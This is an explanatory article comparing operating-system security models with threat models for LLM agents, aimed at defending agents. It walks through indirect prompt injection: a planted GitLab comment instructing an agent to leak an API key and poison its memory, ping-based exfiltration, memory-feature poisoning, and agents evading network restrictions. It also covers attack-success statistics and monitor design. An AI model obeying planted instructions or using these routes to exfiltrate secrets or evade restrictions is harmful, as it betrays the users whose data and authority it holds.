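# Threat models for language-model agents and for operating systems

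## What an operating-system threat model contains and what an LLM agent is

A threat model is a statement of what a system protects, who might attack it, what the attacker can do, and which components the designers trust. Operating systems have needed one since the 1960s, when many users began to share one computer. Agents built on large language models (LLMs) are far newer. An LLM is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is an LLM that calls tools in a loop to complete a task, and the tools can read files, run commands and post messages. Several groups of security researchers have tried to apply the operating-system threat model to agents, since both kinds of system act on a user's behalf and have to stop some of those actions.

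### Assets, adversary and trusted components

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted single computers that could hold classified and unclassified data together and serve users with different clearances. The usual defence was to keep outsiders away from the machine and clear everyone inside for the most secret data on it, which ruled out an internal attacker by definition. A machine shared by people with different clearances loses that protection. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written on behalf of an expert panel, described the remaining threat as a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes and runs programs to take control of the operating system. The panel complained that the designers of commercial systems at the time had planned only for accidents.

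Linux still has much the same adversary. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the Linux kernel documentation, covers the kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and that all other programs depend on. The assets it lists are each user's stored files, memory, running programs and communications, along with the machine's configuration and availability. The adversary is another user of the same machine with no special privileges. Linus Torvalds merged the document only in May 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst* (2026). One reason for writing it was that most of the bugs people send to the kernel's security team are ordinary bugs, which the senders misjudge because they don't know the threat model, according to *Documentation*, a patch on the Linux kernel mailing list.

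The components that must work correctly for the security policy to hold make up the trusted computing base, or TCB. For Linux these include the hardware, the kernel and the administrator's configuration. The kernel developers assume that the processor behaves to specification, and where a processor leaks data anyway they promise only best-effort mitigations. They trust the administrator too. A bug that appears when somebody mounts a maliciously crafted disk image doesn't normally count as a vulnerability, because mounting a disk is a privileged operation and the administrator answers for the disk. Nor does it count as a vulnerability when a user performs an action for which that user already holds the privileges. (This exclusion looks like a technicality, but it turns out to matter a great deal for agents.)

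A boundary separates the TCB from everything else, and on an ordinary machine the processor helps to maintain it. User programs run in a restricted mode that keeps them from reaching the disk or another user's memory directly. To access a file, they have to make a system call, a request that passes control to the kernel.

### The policy and the reference monitor

The security policy sets out which actions and information flows the system allows. Anderson pictures it as a matrix with a row for each subject, such as a user or program, and a column for each object, such as a file or device. The cell where they meet shows whether the subject may read, write to or execute the object. Systems often store the matrix by column, as access control lists. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines such a list as the principals authorised to access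 some object. A principal is the user, program or other party on whose authority an action happens, and Saltzer and Schroeder also treat it as the party to hold accountable when something goes wrong.

A policy needs something to enforce it. The reference monitor is the mechanism that checks every access against the policy, and Anderson set three criteria for it:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
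- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and those tests must be demonstrably complete.

An attacker who can alter the monitor can switch it off. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same criteria. And if nobody can show that the monitor works in all cases, there is no basis for certifying the system as secure.

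Anderson applied the criteria to GCOS III, an operating system running on a Honeywell computer. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to go through the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended, so the system didn't always invoke the monitor. Counting the supervisor itself as the monitor would make the monitor roughly 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to analyse completely. Several penetration exercises against GCOS III had also succeeded, which is evidence that it did not resist tampering. Mainstream kernels today are even larger, so the size criterion is better read as an ideal that Linux also misses than as a description of working operating systems.

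Anderson also lists what the concept leaves out. It assumes that the system always identifies every user correctly, that somebody guards the machine and its communication lines, and that the hardware works.

Saltzer and Schroeder added eight design principles, two of which come up often in writing on agents. Least privilege requires every program and user to hold only the permissions the job needs. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also reduces the number of programs to audit after a misuse. In their example, an airline reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but the airline may not want him to be able to print a list of everyone on a flight.

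Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, since checking the wrong party's authority is useless. If it stores the result of a check to save time, it must update that result whenever permissions change. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine a design more closely.

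### One file request

Suppose a text editor, running for a user named Ana, tries to open a file. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the path that the request takes through a Linux kernel with the paper's framework for adding access rules.

1. The editor makes the open system call and supplies a path name.
2. The kernel translates the path name into an inode, its internal record of the file.
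3. It runs error checks.
4. It applies the ordinary permissions, which the file's owner can set. These are mostly a matter of comparing the user ID attached to the editor with the IDs that have access.
5. Just before the access itself, a hook in the kernel code calls the security module, if the administrator has loaded one. The module examines the context of the request against its own policy and returns a yes or a no.
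6. The kernel opens the file or returns an error code.

In most cases the module can only add restrictions. If the ordinary permissions don't allow the access, the kernel denies it without calling the module.

The hook sits between step 1 and the device, the only place where the full context of the request is available. Intercepting requests at step 1 would have been easier, but at that point the kernel has only a path name, and an attacker might make the name point to a different file between the check and the use. *Linux Security Module Framework* (2002), a paper on the same design, adds that checking next to the device is no better, because by then the kernel has discarded the path name. The design is still in use, although *Linux Security Modules*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the framework as optional and says it adds no security without a module.

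The same request from the same user under the same policy always gets the same answer. Nothing written inside the file affects these permission checks. Even if the file began with a sentence granting everyone access, the kernel would return the same answer as for an empty file.

### The agent loop

An LLM only produces text, so it can't open a file itself. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions and builds the model's input. The model's context is all the text it receives at one step (instructions, files, tool results, notes).

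Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) write the loop as an algorithm in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They derived it from OpenClaw and similar agents, which are open-source, run on the user's own machine and accept third-party extensions. They set aside coding agents such as Claude Code because they consider these more tightly controlled, but they count them as instances of the same pattern.

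The loop begins with an event $e$, such as a message from the user or a scheduled trigger. The harness first assembles a system prompt:

$$p_s = f(I, M_e, T, S, C_e)$$

Here $I$ is the agent's standing identity and instructions, $M_e$ is the long-term memory that seems relevant to the event, $T$ is the set of available tools, $S$ is the descriptions of installed skills, and $C_e$ is the session so far. The function $f$ only converts these into text. The user's message becomes a second prompt, $p_u$, and the two prompts start a message list.

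Then the harness sends the list to the model and appends the model's output to it. If the output is a tool call, the harness parses it, runs the tool with the given arguments, and appends the result. It repeats these steps with the longer list until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps. Pirch and colleagues use the example of a user who wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The model emits a call to a weather service, the harness appends the forecast to the list, and the model, now with the forecast in its context, emits a call that writes the spreadsheet.

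So in every round, a proposed action exists only as text before the harness carries it out, and that is the natural point to check it. But there is only one list, and anything that enters it in an early round can influence any tool call in a later one. The user may not see much of the list, because how much appears on screen depends on the agent's settings and the channel through which it reports.

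### What goes into the context

A tool is an executable program with defined arguments, such as one that writes a file, searches the web or runs a shell command. A skill is a prose description of how to achieve a goal with the tools, and it may include tools of its own. The model picks the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context. For this reason, Pirch and colleagues warn against thinking of a skill as a fixed workflow. A skill is quite unlike a program whose instructions a reviewer can inspect beforehand. Online marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones.

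The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to agents. An MCP server is a separate program, often a third party's, that offers the harness tools and written descriptions of what they do. These descriptions also enter the context and are meant to influence the model, which has no other way to learn how to use the tools. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, accordingly class MCP descriptions as external instructions.

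Persistent notes are text that the agent saves in one session and the harness loads in a later one. They record the user's preferences and facts about earlier work. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the standing instructions are also plain text files and usually include some security guidance. This guidance affects the agent only as text the model reads, so later text in the context can override it.

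This makes agents vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the adversary as someone who controls or influences web pages, documents, repository content or tool outputs, and who needs neither access to the model's internals nor an earlier break-in. The attacker only has to place text where the agent will read it, whereas Anderson's malicious user needed an account and had to write a program.

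The same paper reviews eleven real attacks. In one, a prompt hidden in a code file instructed Claude Code to read sensitive data, such as API keys (secret strings that identify programs to online services), and send it out with the network command ping. Claude Code required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but ping was mistakenly exempt. Ping looks up the address of any domain name it is given, so including the stolen data in the name delivers it to the attacker's server. In another attack, an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the persistent notes that ChatGPT's macOS app keeps in its "Memories" feature. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker, encoded in the address of an invisible image.

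### Issue 745

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate one of their arguments with a developer who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site for hosting software projects, and then summarise the issue. Their example involves no attacker. Suppose the developer instead asks a coding agent on her own machine to summarise issue 745 and reply to it.

The agent has the repository (the project's source code) and a shell, where it can run any command the developer could run. One file on the machine holds an API key. The agent also keeps notes from one session to the next. The issue is public, and one of the comments is from a stranger. After a plausible remark about the bug, the stranger tells any agent reading the comment to open the key file, paste its contents into the reply, and save a note to do the same with future issues.

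In the first round, the message list contains the harness's instructions, the tool descriptions, the notes and the developer's request. The model emits a call that fetches the issue. The harness runs the call and appends the text of every comment, including the stranger's. In the next round, the model therefore receives the developer's request and the stranger's comment in the same list. It may write a summary, but it may also emit a shell command that prints the key file. How often models do this is an empirical question.

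If it does, the harness starts the command, and the command makes an `open` system call. The file exists, the developer owns it, and the shell runs under her user ID, so the kernel grants access. The key enters the context, the model writes a reply containing it, and the harness posts the reply under the developer's name. If the model has also saved the note, her next session starts with the stranger's instruction already in the context.

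Every kernel check worked correctly here. Under the Linux threat model there is no vulnerability to report, because the command used only privileges that the developer already held. The command also met Anderson's requirement that a program reach only what its user is authorised to reach, even though it served someone other than the developer.

One response is to redraw the boundary around the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted, much as a kernel treats a process (Pirch and colleagues instead liken it to a user). The TCB then consists of the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and a reference monitor. The boundary lies at the interfaces through which the agent reads files, executes commands, uses the network or updates its stored state. An authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer sets the policy, and outside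 content can't extend it. If the model proposes a forbidden action and the monitor blocks it before execution, no security violation has occurred.

An LLM agent's threat model has, at least on paper, all the parts of an operating-system threat model. It is less clear that those parts are as effective for an agent, because the older model rests on assumptions that nobody had much reason to state while the untrusted party was an ordinary program. One is that the trusted core applies fixed rules, whereas many agents leave part of the enforcement to a model whose output can vary from one run to the next. The older model also assumes that a file's contents don't change what the system permits, that the policy is written before a request arrives, that each request passes a point where its source and target are both known, and that a user's ID on an action is good evidence that the action is hers.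 Which of these assumptions still hold when the program making the requests is an agent working on issue 745?

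## Determinism and the trusted computing base

The Linux kernel applies the same rules whenever it opens a file, whatever the file contains. In December 2025 Christodorescu and colleagues argued that agents lose this property, because an agent's trusted computing base (TCB) contains an LLM and is therefore probabilistic. They think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a TCB. They may well be right, but "probabilistic" is a poor name for the problem. Operating systems use random numbers in several defences, and engineers can make an LLM give the same answer to the same prompt every time without making it any safer.

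### Four meanings of "deterministic"

Someone who calls a security mechanism deterministic may mean any of four things:

- It is repeatable: the same input always produces the same output.
- It is specified: a written rule fixes which output each input should produce.
- It is verifiable: someone can show that it follows the rule for all inputs, including those that nobody has tested.
- It is hard to steer: an attacker who controls part of the input can't obtain a decision that the policy forbids.

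A kernel's permission check is supposed to have all four properties. Many other mechanisms have only some of them.

| Mechanism | Repeatable | Specified | Verifiable for all inputs | Hard to steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a random key | No, a new key gives new output | Yes | Yes, if a mathematical problem is as hard as it seems | Yes, at astronomical odds |
| Stack canary, address randomisation | No | Yes | Yes, including the odds of a lucky guess | Yes, until the secret leaks |
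| 4-bit memory tag | No | Yes | Yes, including the odds | Partly, since one guess in 16 works |
| Permission check with a race condition | No | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Processor with a speculative-execution leak | Yes, in its results | Its results, but not its timing | Not for timing | No |
| LLM with sampling switched off | Yes, if inference is reproducible | No | No | No |

An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software that runs it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. With sampling switched off, the software always picks the most probable token. A hosted model's output may still vary a little, because the server's rounding errors can depend on which other requests it is handling at the same moment. Engineers can remove that variation too, though doing so slows the model. The model is then a fixed function from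 text to text. If the stranger's comment on issue 745 gets the API key out of it once, the comment will do so every time the context is the same, and the stranger can rehearse the attack on a private copy of the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that deterministic inference can still produce prohibited actions when an attacker changes the input. Unsafe behaviour can also occur without an attacker. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated household robot on GPT-4o mini with the sampling temperature at zero, and without a monitor its behaviour was unsafe in 40.63% of cases.

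The random defences in the table work differently. A stack canary is a secret random value stored between a function's working data and the address where the program will continue when the function ends. An attacker who writes past the end of the data to change that address also overwrites the canary, and the program aborts when it detects the change. Address randomisation loads code and data at unpredictable locations, so the attacker doesn't know where to send the program. Memory tagging, a feature of recent Arm processors, attaches a 4-bit tag to each 16-byte block of memory and another to each pointer. The processor blocks an access if the tags differ, but a stray pointer with a random tag still has a 1 in 16 chance of matching.

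The same attack on a defense that relies on a secret random number may fail today and succeed tomorrow. Security engineers accept this because the defender draws the number from a known distribution and attackers must commit to an attack without seeing it, so the odds hold whichever attack they choose. An LLM's "1% failure rate" is an average over the attacks the testers used, and a real attacker can use others. Sampling adds some randomness, but the attacker's text also shifts the sampling probabilities.

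Ordinary systems also fail in ways that have little to do with random numbers. If a program checks a path name and opens the file a moment later, it has a race condition: the result depends on whether an attacker has swapped the file in between, and the attacker can repeat the swap until the timing works. Speculative-execution leaks, by contrast, can occur even when the program's results are correct and repeatable, because the processor's specification covers results but not timing. To save time, a processor carries out instructions before it is clear that the program needs them, and discards the results if it doesn't. The discarded work still changes the contents of the processor's cache, and another program can infer secrets by timing its own memory accesses.

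### The probabilistic-TCB argument

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the no-execute bit. This hardware flag marks a region of memory as data, which the processor then never runs as instructions, so an attacker who writes machine code into a text buffer can't run it there. They ask whether anyone could build a memory-safety defence on a bit that worked only with some probability.

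Whether a protection bit that fails 1% of the time is still useful depends on where the failures come from. Suppose the processor had an independent 99% chance of blocking each forbidden access, and crashed the program whenever it blocked one. The bit would then do better than a 4-bit memory tag, which phone makers consider worth shipping even though it stops only 15 in 16 stray accesses. If the bit instead always failed on the same 1% of byte patterns, attackers would find one of those patterns and use it every time. An LLM's failures are far more like the second kind.

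The paper gives three reasons why a probabilistic TCB undermines security. First, if a monitor correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. Second, nobody can prove that an LLM will always enforce a policy, whereas such proofs are possible in principle for ordinary software. Third, because LLMs compute with continuous quantities rather than a discrete set of instructions, attackers can use search and optimisation to find inputs that look harmless but cause violations. The third reason is the most serious, since it would still apply if the developers switched sampling off. It also fits the paper's definition of a TCB as something the attacker cannot influence, since a model that reads a stranger's comment fails that definition even if its outputs are repeatable.

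The argument has four premises, all open to dispute: a system's guarantees rest on its TCB, an agent's TCB contains a model, nobody can prove how the model will behave on every input, and attackers choose the inputs and can try again.

Hardly any system in daily use has a strict security guarantee. Mainstream kernels are far too large to verify, so people rely on layered defences and regular patches. An agent without a proof isn't obviously in a worse position. Christodorescu and colleagues also set a very high bar by seeking security against attackers with unlimited computing power. Such attackers could factor large numbers, yet their paper cites the difficulty of factoring as a model of a good security assumption. These objections weaken the case for demanding proof, but kernels and models still differ. A kernel bug breaks an existing rule, so developers can recognise and fix it. *Agent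 Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an LLM that decides what to permit has no formal specification of which actions to allow after which histories. Without one, developers have no defined behaviour to restore.

The premise that the model belongs to the TCB is the easiest to avoid, because designers can move the model out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, whose author list overlaps with that of the earlier paper, does this. If a fixed rule stops the agent's shell from reading the key file, the rule holds whatever the comment on issue 745 says, and the model's randomness matters no more than that of any other untrusted program. The later paper therefore applies the probabilistic argument only to LLMs that write the security policy or act as the reference monitor. It also accepts that probabilistic bounds can make a TCB predictable if a cryptographic hardness assumption supports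 them.

This is the best reply to the argument, and it works for every decision that fixed rules can make. The model still makes the other decisions. For example, a rule that lets the agent post a reply can't check whether the reply is an honest summary. When users state tasks in ordinary language, someone or something also has to turn each task into rules, and if a model does that, it is back in the TCB. Fixed software isn't automatically a sound core either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. The restriction on direct connections was in place, but the service could make requests on the agents' behalf.

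Christodorescu and colleagues review a decade of work on verifying neural networks, which shows that some properties of a model can be proved. Some methods turn the network and a desired property into a mathematical query, and a solver then either proves the property for every input in some region or finds a counterexample. Others run faster but can miss counterexamples. A typical property is that a classifier's answer stays the same when its input changes by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. No one has a comparable formula for "learns from the stranger's comment which version has the bug, but ignores the stranger's instructions", so the first obstacle is specifying the property, before any attempt to verify it. Agents make this harder still because third parties supply the tool results, the results return to the context and affect later steps, and nearly all of it is natural language.

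Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, blame non-determinism instead. They write that it makes guarantees comparable to those for ordinary software "fundamentally unattainable". This runs several properties together. Computer scientists have verified randomised programs for decades, with tools called probabilistic model checkers, and *ProbGuard* relies on one of them. (Haoyu Wang and Jun Sun are authors of both papers.)

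Finally, the attacker may not be able to retry freely. The stranger has to post from an account that GitLab can suspend, and may never find out whether an agent read the comment, although an agent's reply on a public issue is visible to everyone. A single planted comment also counts as many attempts if many agents read it. Attackers who can try many times tend to succeed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a public competition in which, it reports, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. The participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

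### What an extra attempt is worth

Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It fails with probability $1-p$, and if the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 1%, this comes to about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. One per cent is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports this rate for tests against an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques, and describes it as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. Cutting $p$ to 0.1% is a real improvement, but the attacker can still reach 95% with about 3,000 attempts, which a script can make.

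Guessing a 128-bit key is also a matter of chance. There are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ keys, so a machine that tried a billion a second for ten billion years would have roughly one chance in a trillion of finding the right one. The defender can double the attacker's work by making the key one bit longer, which takes almost no extra computation. Nobody knows of a similarly easy way to multiply the work of attacking a language model.

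Short secrets rely on wrong guesses having consequences. An attacker facing a 4-bit memory tag has a 6.25% chance per attempt, which is worse for the defender than the 1% model. If wrong guesses had no consequences, an attacker could make 47 attempts and have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But when a wrong guess crashes the program, it leaves a record that somebody may investigate. If the operator takes the service down after three crashes, the attacker's overall chance is about 18%. Stack canaries lose much of their value when an attacker can cause crashes without consequences. Some servers start a new copy of themselves for each connection, and every copy inherits the same canary. An attacker can then guess the canary one byte at a time, because if the copy doesn't crash, the byte was correct. On 64-bit Linux, where a canary typically has seven random bytes, this takes at most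 1,792 guesses, whereas the whole canary has $2^{56}$ possible values.

An agent's refusal is closer to a crash that lets the attacker easily retry than to one that ends the attack and alerts the defender. If the model ignores an instruction planted in a stranger's comment, it still writes its summary, and the stranger can post another comment with different wording. A harness could imitate the second kind of crash by ending the session and alerting the developer whenever it detected a planted instruction, but any stranger could then stop the agent from working by posting one.

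Developers often add a second filter, such as another model that inspects the tool results or the proposed actions. If each of two filters misses 1% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that together they miss one in 10,000. The correct calculation is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

and the last factor is 1% only if the two filters fail independently. If half of the attacks that get past the first filter also get past the second, the pair misses 0.5%. Over 300 attempts the attacker then has a 78% chance of success, against 3% if the failures were independent. Filters that are both language models have some reason to fail together, since they read the same text and may have learned from similar data. An attacker who knows about both can also look for text that defeats both, and *Agent Security is a Systems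 Problem* cites work in which attackers bypassed a model and its guard jointly. A file permission would be a better second layer than another model, because wording that confuses the model has no effect on it.

### Measured success over repeated attempts

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, gives some of the earliest government figures on agent hijacking. It describes tests on agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the previous October. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent carries out a legitimate task and encounters planted instructions. The agent counted as hijacked if it completed the attacker's task. For five such tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, the average success rate was 57% on a single attempt. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times,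 the average rose to 80%.

In a separate exercise, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some user tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in simulated workplaces they were not designed for.

"Probabilistic" can mean that a model's output varies between runs or that an attack's success depends on its wording, and these two results show the effects separately. CAISI attributes the first increase to variation in the model's output when the same attack is repeated. A perfectly repeatable model would have removed that increase, because attacks that failed once would have kept failing. The rise from 11% to 81% came from a better choice of text, and reproducible inference would not have prevented it. The two experiments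 used different tasks, so the sizes of the increases aren't strictly comparable, but an attacker clearly gains a great deal from writing a better attack.

Since then, some developers have published results for repeated attempts in their system cards, which describe a model's tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports tests on an agent that operates a graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026) quotes the system card of Claude Opus 5, which used a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The last column below gives the formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate.

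| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| The same | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
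| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured figures are all lower than the formula predicts, probably because $p$ differs from one scenario to the next. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Using the average of 5%, the formula predicts 99% after 100 attempts, but the true figure levels off at 50%. CAISI did find large differences between its five tasks. This variation only modestly reassures the defender, because an attacker who can choose will choose the tasks on which attacks work. The attempts in a benchmark may also be less inventive than a person's. Anthropic says that human security researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering new attacks.

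The figures also depend on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without extra safeguards. In the graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Opus 5 is a large step forward by these measures. On the newer benchmark, the best model from another developer was Muse Spark at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. According to TechFeed, this benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 widely applicable attacks, and was introduced because Claude models had nearly saturated the older one. The 63% for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 therefore come from different tests and don't measure progress between those models. An attacker who writes new text specifically for Opus 5, as the two government institutes did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, might do considerably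 better than 2.0%. Comparing developers is harder still because they publish different results. When VentureBeat compared them at the time of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's system card showed how attack success grew with the number of attempts, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software with safeguards in place. Without the safeguards, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 3.70% for Opus 5 with extended thinking, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 had a lower rate of 0.93%, but it did worse than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

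An attack's true success rate can be above zero even if it never succeeds in testing. If each scenario is one independent trial, no successes in 129 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts about 90% of the time. More trials without a success would lower the upper bound, but the calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, and running more of the same tests doesn't support that assumption.

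### Statistical guarantees

Wang and colleagues try to make statistical assurance more rigorous with ProbGuard, a monitor that estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. An expert first describes the situation with yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state. The developers then record runs of the agent and count how often each state follows each other state. For instance, when the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen, the stove was on in the next state in 31 of 184 cases (16.85%). The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. While the agent works, the monitor looks up the probability of never reaching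 the unsafe state from the current one. If that probability is below a threshold, the monitor halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The guarantee concerns the accuracy of this probability. If $P$ is the true chance of staying safe and $\hat{P}$ the estimate, then with enough recorded runs

$$\Pr(|\hat{P}-P| \le \varepsilon) \ge 1-\delta$$

Wang and colleagues analyse the case $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so the estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. This limits the error of the estimate but not the harm. A robot that is almost certain to start a fire satisfies the inequality if $\hat{P}$ is also close to zero. A margin of ten points is also far too wide to certify a failure rate of 1%.

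Wang and colleagues calculate that a guarantee for the property the monitor checks requires between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs. A stronger guarantee, which covers many properties at once, requires from 530 to about 100,000 runs for the household robot. The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, which is too few for either guarantee. Wang and colleagues say they chose a small number to see whether the monitor is useful in practice.

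At its strictest threshold, the monitor cut unsafe behaviour from 40.63% to 2.60% by halting the robot, but the share of completed tasks fell from 59.38% to 10.42%. Adding a warning to the prompt instead left unsafe behaviour at 14.07% and completion at 47.74%. The warning is the better trade-off for most purposes, but it works only if the model follows it, whereas a halt doesn't depend on the model.

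The guarantee also assumes that the agent's future depends only on the current state and that the recorded runs resemble the ones the monitor will check. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of states. The developers draw inputs uniformly by default, and they can adjust this if they know the real distribution. The second assumption is plausible for a kitchen, but an attacker chooses the inputs after the developers have finished recording.

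Suppose a team recorded a thousand runs of a coding agent on ordinary GitLab issues. The agent would hardly ever go from reading an issue to opening a key file, so the chain would give that step a very low probability. The stranger's comment on issue 745 could make the step almost certain without changing the monitor's estimate. The team could add a fact to the state, such as whether the context contains text from outsiders, but the estimate for that state would be an average over the outsiders' comments in the recordings, and the stranger can write a comment unlike any of them. A file permission that keeps the agent away from the key doesn't depend on such an estimate.

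## Instructions and data in the same context

The model should use the stranger's comment on issue 745 only as material for a summary. The attack works if the model treats part of the comment as an instruction. Engineers have mostly solved this kind of problem in two well-known cases by preventing data from becoming instructions. Nobody has yet done the same for agents, and the right separation isn't obvious, since a useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it comes across.

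### Code and data in ordinary software

A computer stores a program's code and data in the same memory, as bytes. In a buffer overflow attack, the attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, so the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory. The attacker then gets the processor to run some of that data as code. Operating systems counter this with a rule called W⊕X ("write xor execute"), under which a region of memory may be writable or executable, but not both. They set the no-execute bit on writable regions and keep the program's own code in memory that an attacker can't write to.

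SQL injection is a similar attack on databases. Suppose a shop's website builds each database command by pasting the customer's search term into a line of SQL, the language that most databases use. A customer who types a quotation mark and then some SQL can end the search term early, and the database runs the rest as a command. Prepared statements, also called parameterised queries, prevent this. The website sends the command with a blank where the search term goes, and the database interprets the command before the term is filled in. The database then treats the term as data, whatever it contains.

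Return-oriented programming can get around W⊕X. The attacker overwrites the return addresses of the program's functions, so the processor runs short pieces of the program's own code in an order the attacker picks. The attacker's data never runs as code, but it still controls what the program does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a comparable gap for agents, in which false data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even if the agent follows no outside instruction. If a comment on issue 745 wrongly says that version 2.1 contains the fix, the agent may repeat this to everyone who uses the project, under the developer's name.

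### One stream of tokens

The harness tracks which text came from the developer and which came from GitLab, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. The harness usually inserts markers between the parts, and it can stop outsiders from forging them by using reserved tokens that ordinary text never produces. But the markers are also input, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training, whereas a processor enforces the no-execute bit in hardware.

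In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data, so parameterised queries enforce a distinction that already exists. An LLM, he writes, only ever predicts the "next token". Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions or mark which text is data, but the underlying technology does not separate the two. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, and people who expect one will build systems that depend on it. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases and few had protected them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build LLMs into most of their applications.

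The conclusion seems right, but "next token" isn't a very good reason for it. Memory also contains only bytes, and a model that predicts tokens can learn many distinctions, such as that between a narrator and a speaking character. But an LLM offers no guarantee that a learned distinction will hold up on text an attacker has chosen, though researchers can measure how well it does.

### The confused deputy

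In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it holds authority from one party and another party gets it to misuse that authority.

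His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. To send debugging output to the billing file, a user would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, and ordinary users would not have had one.

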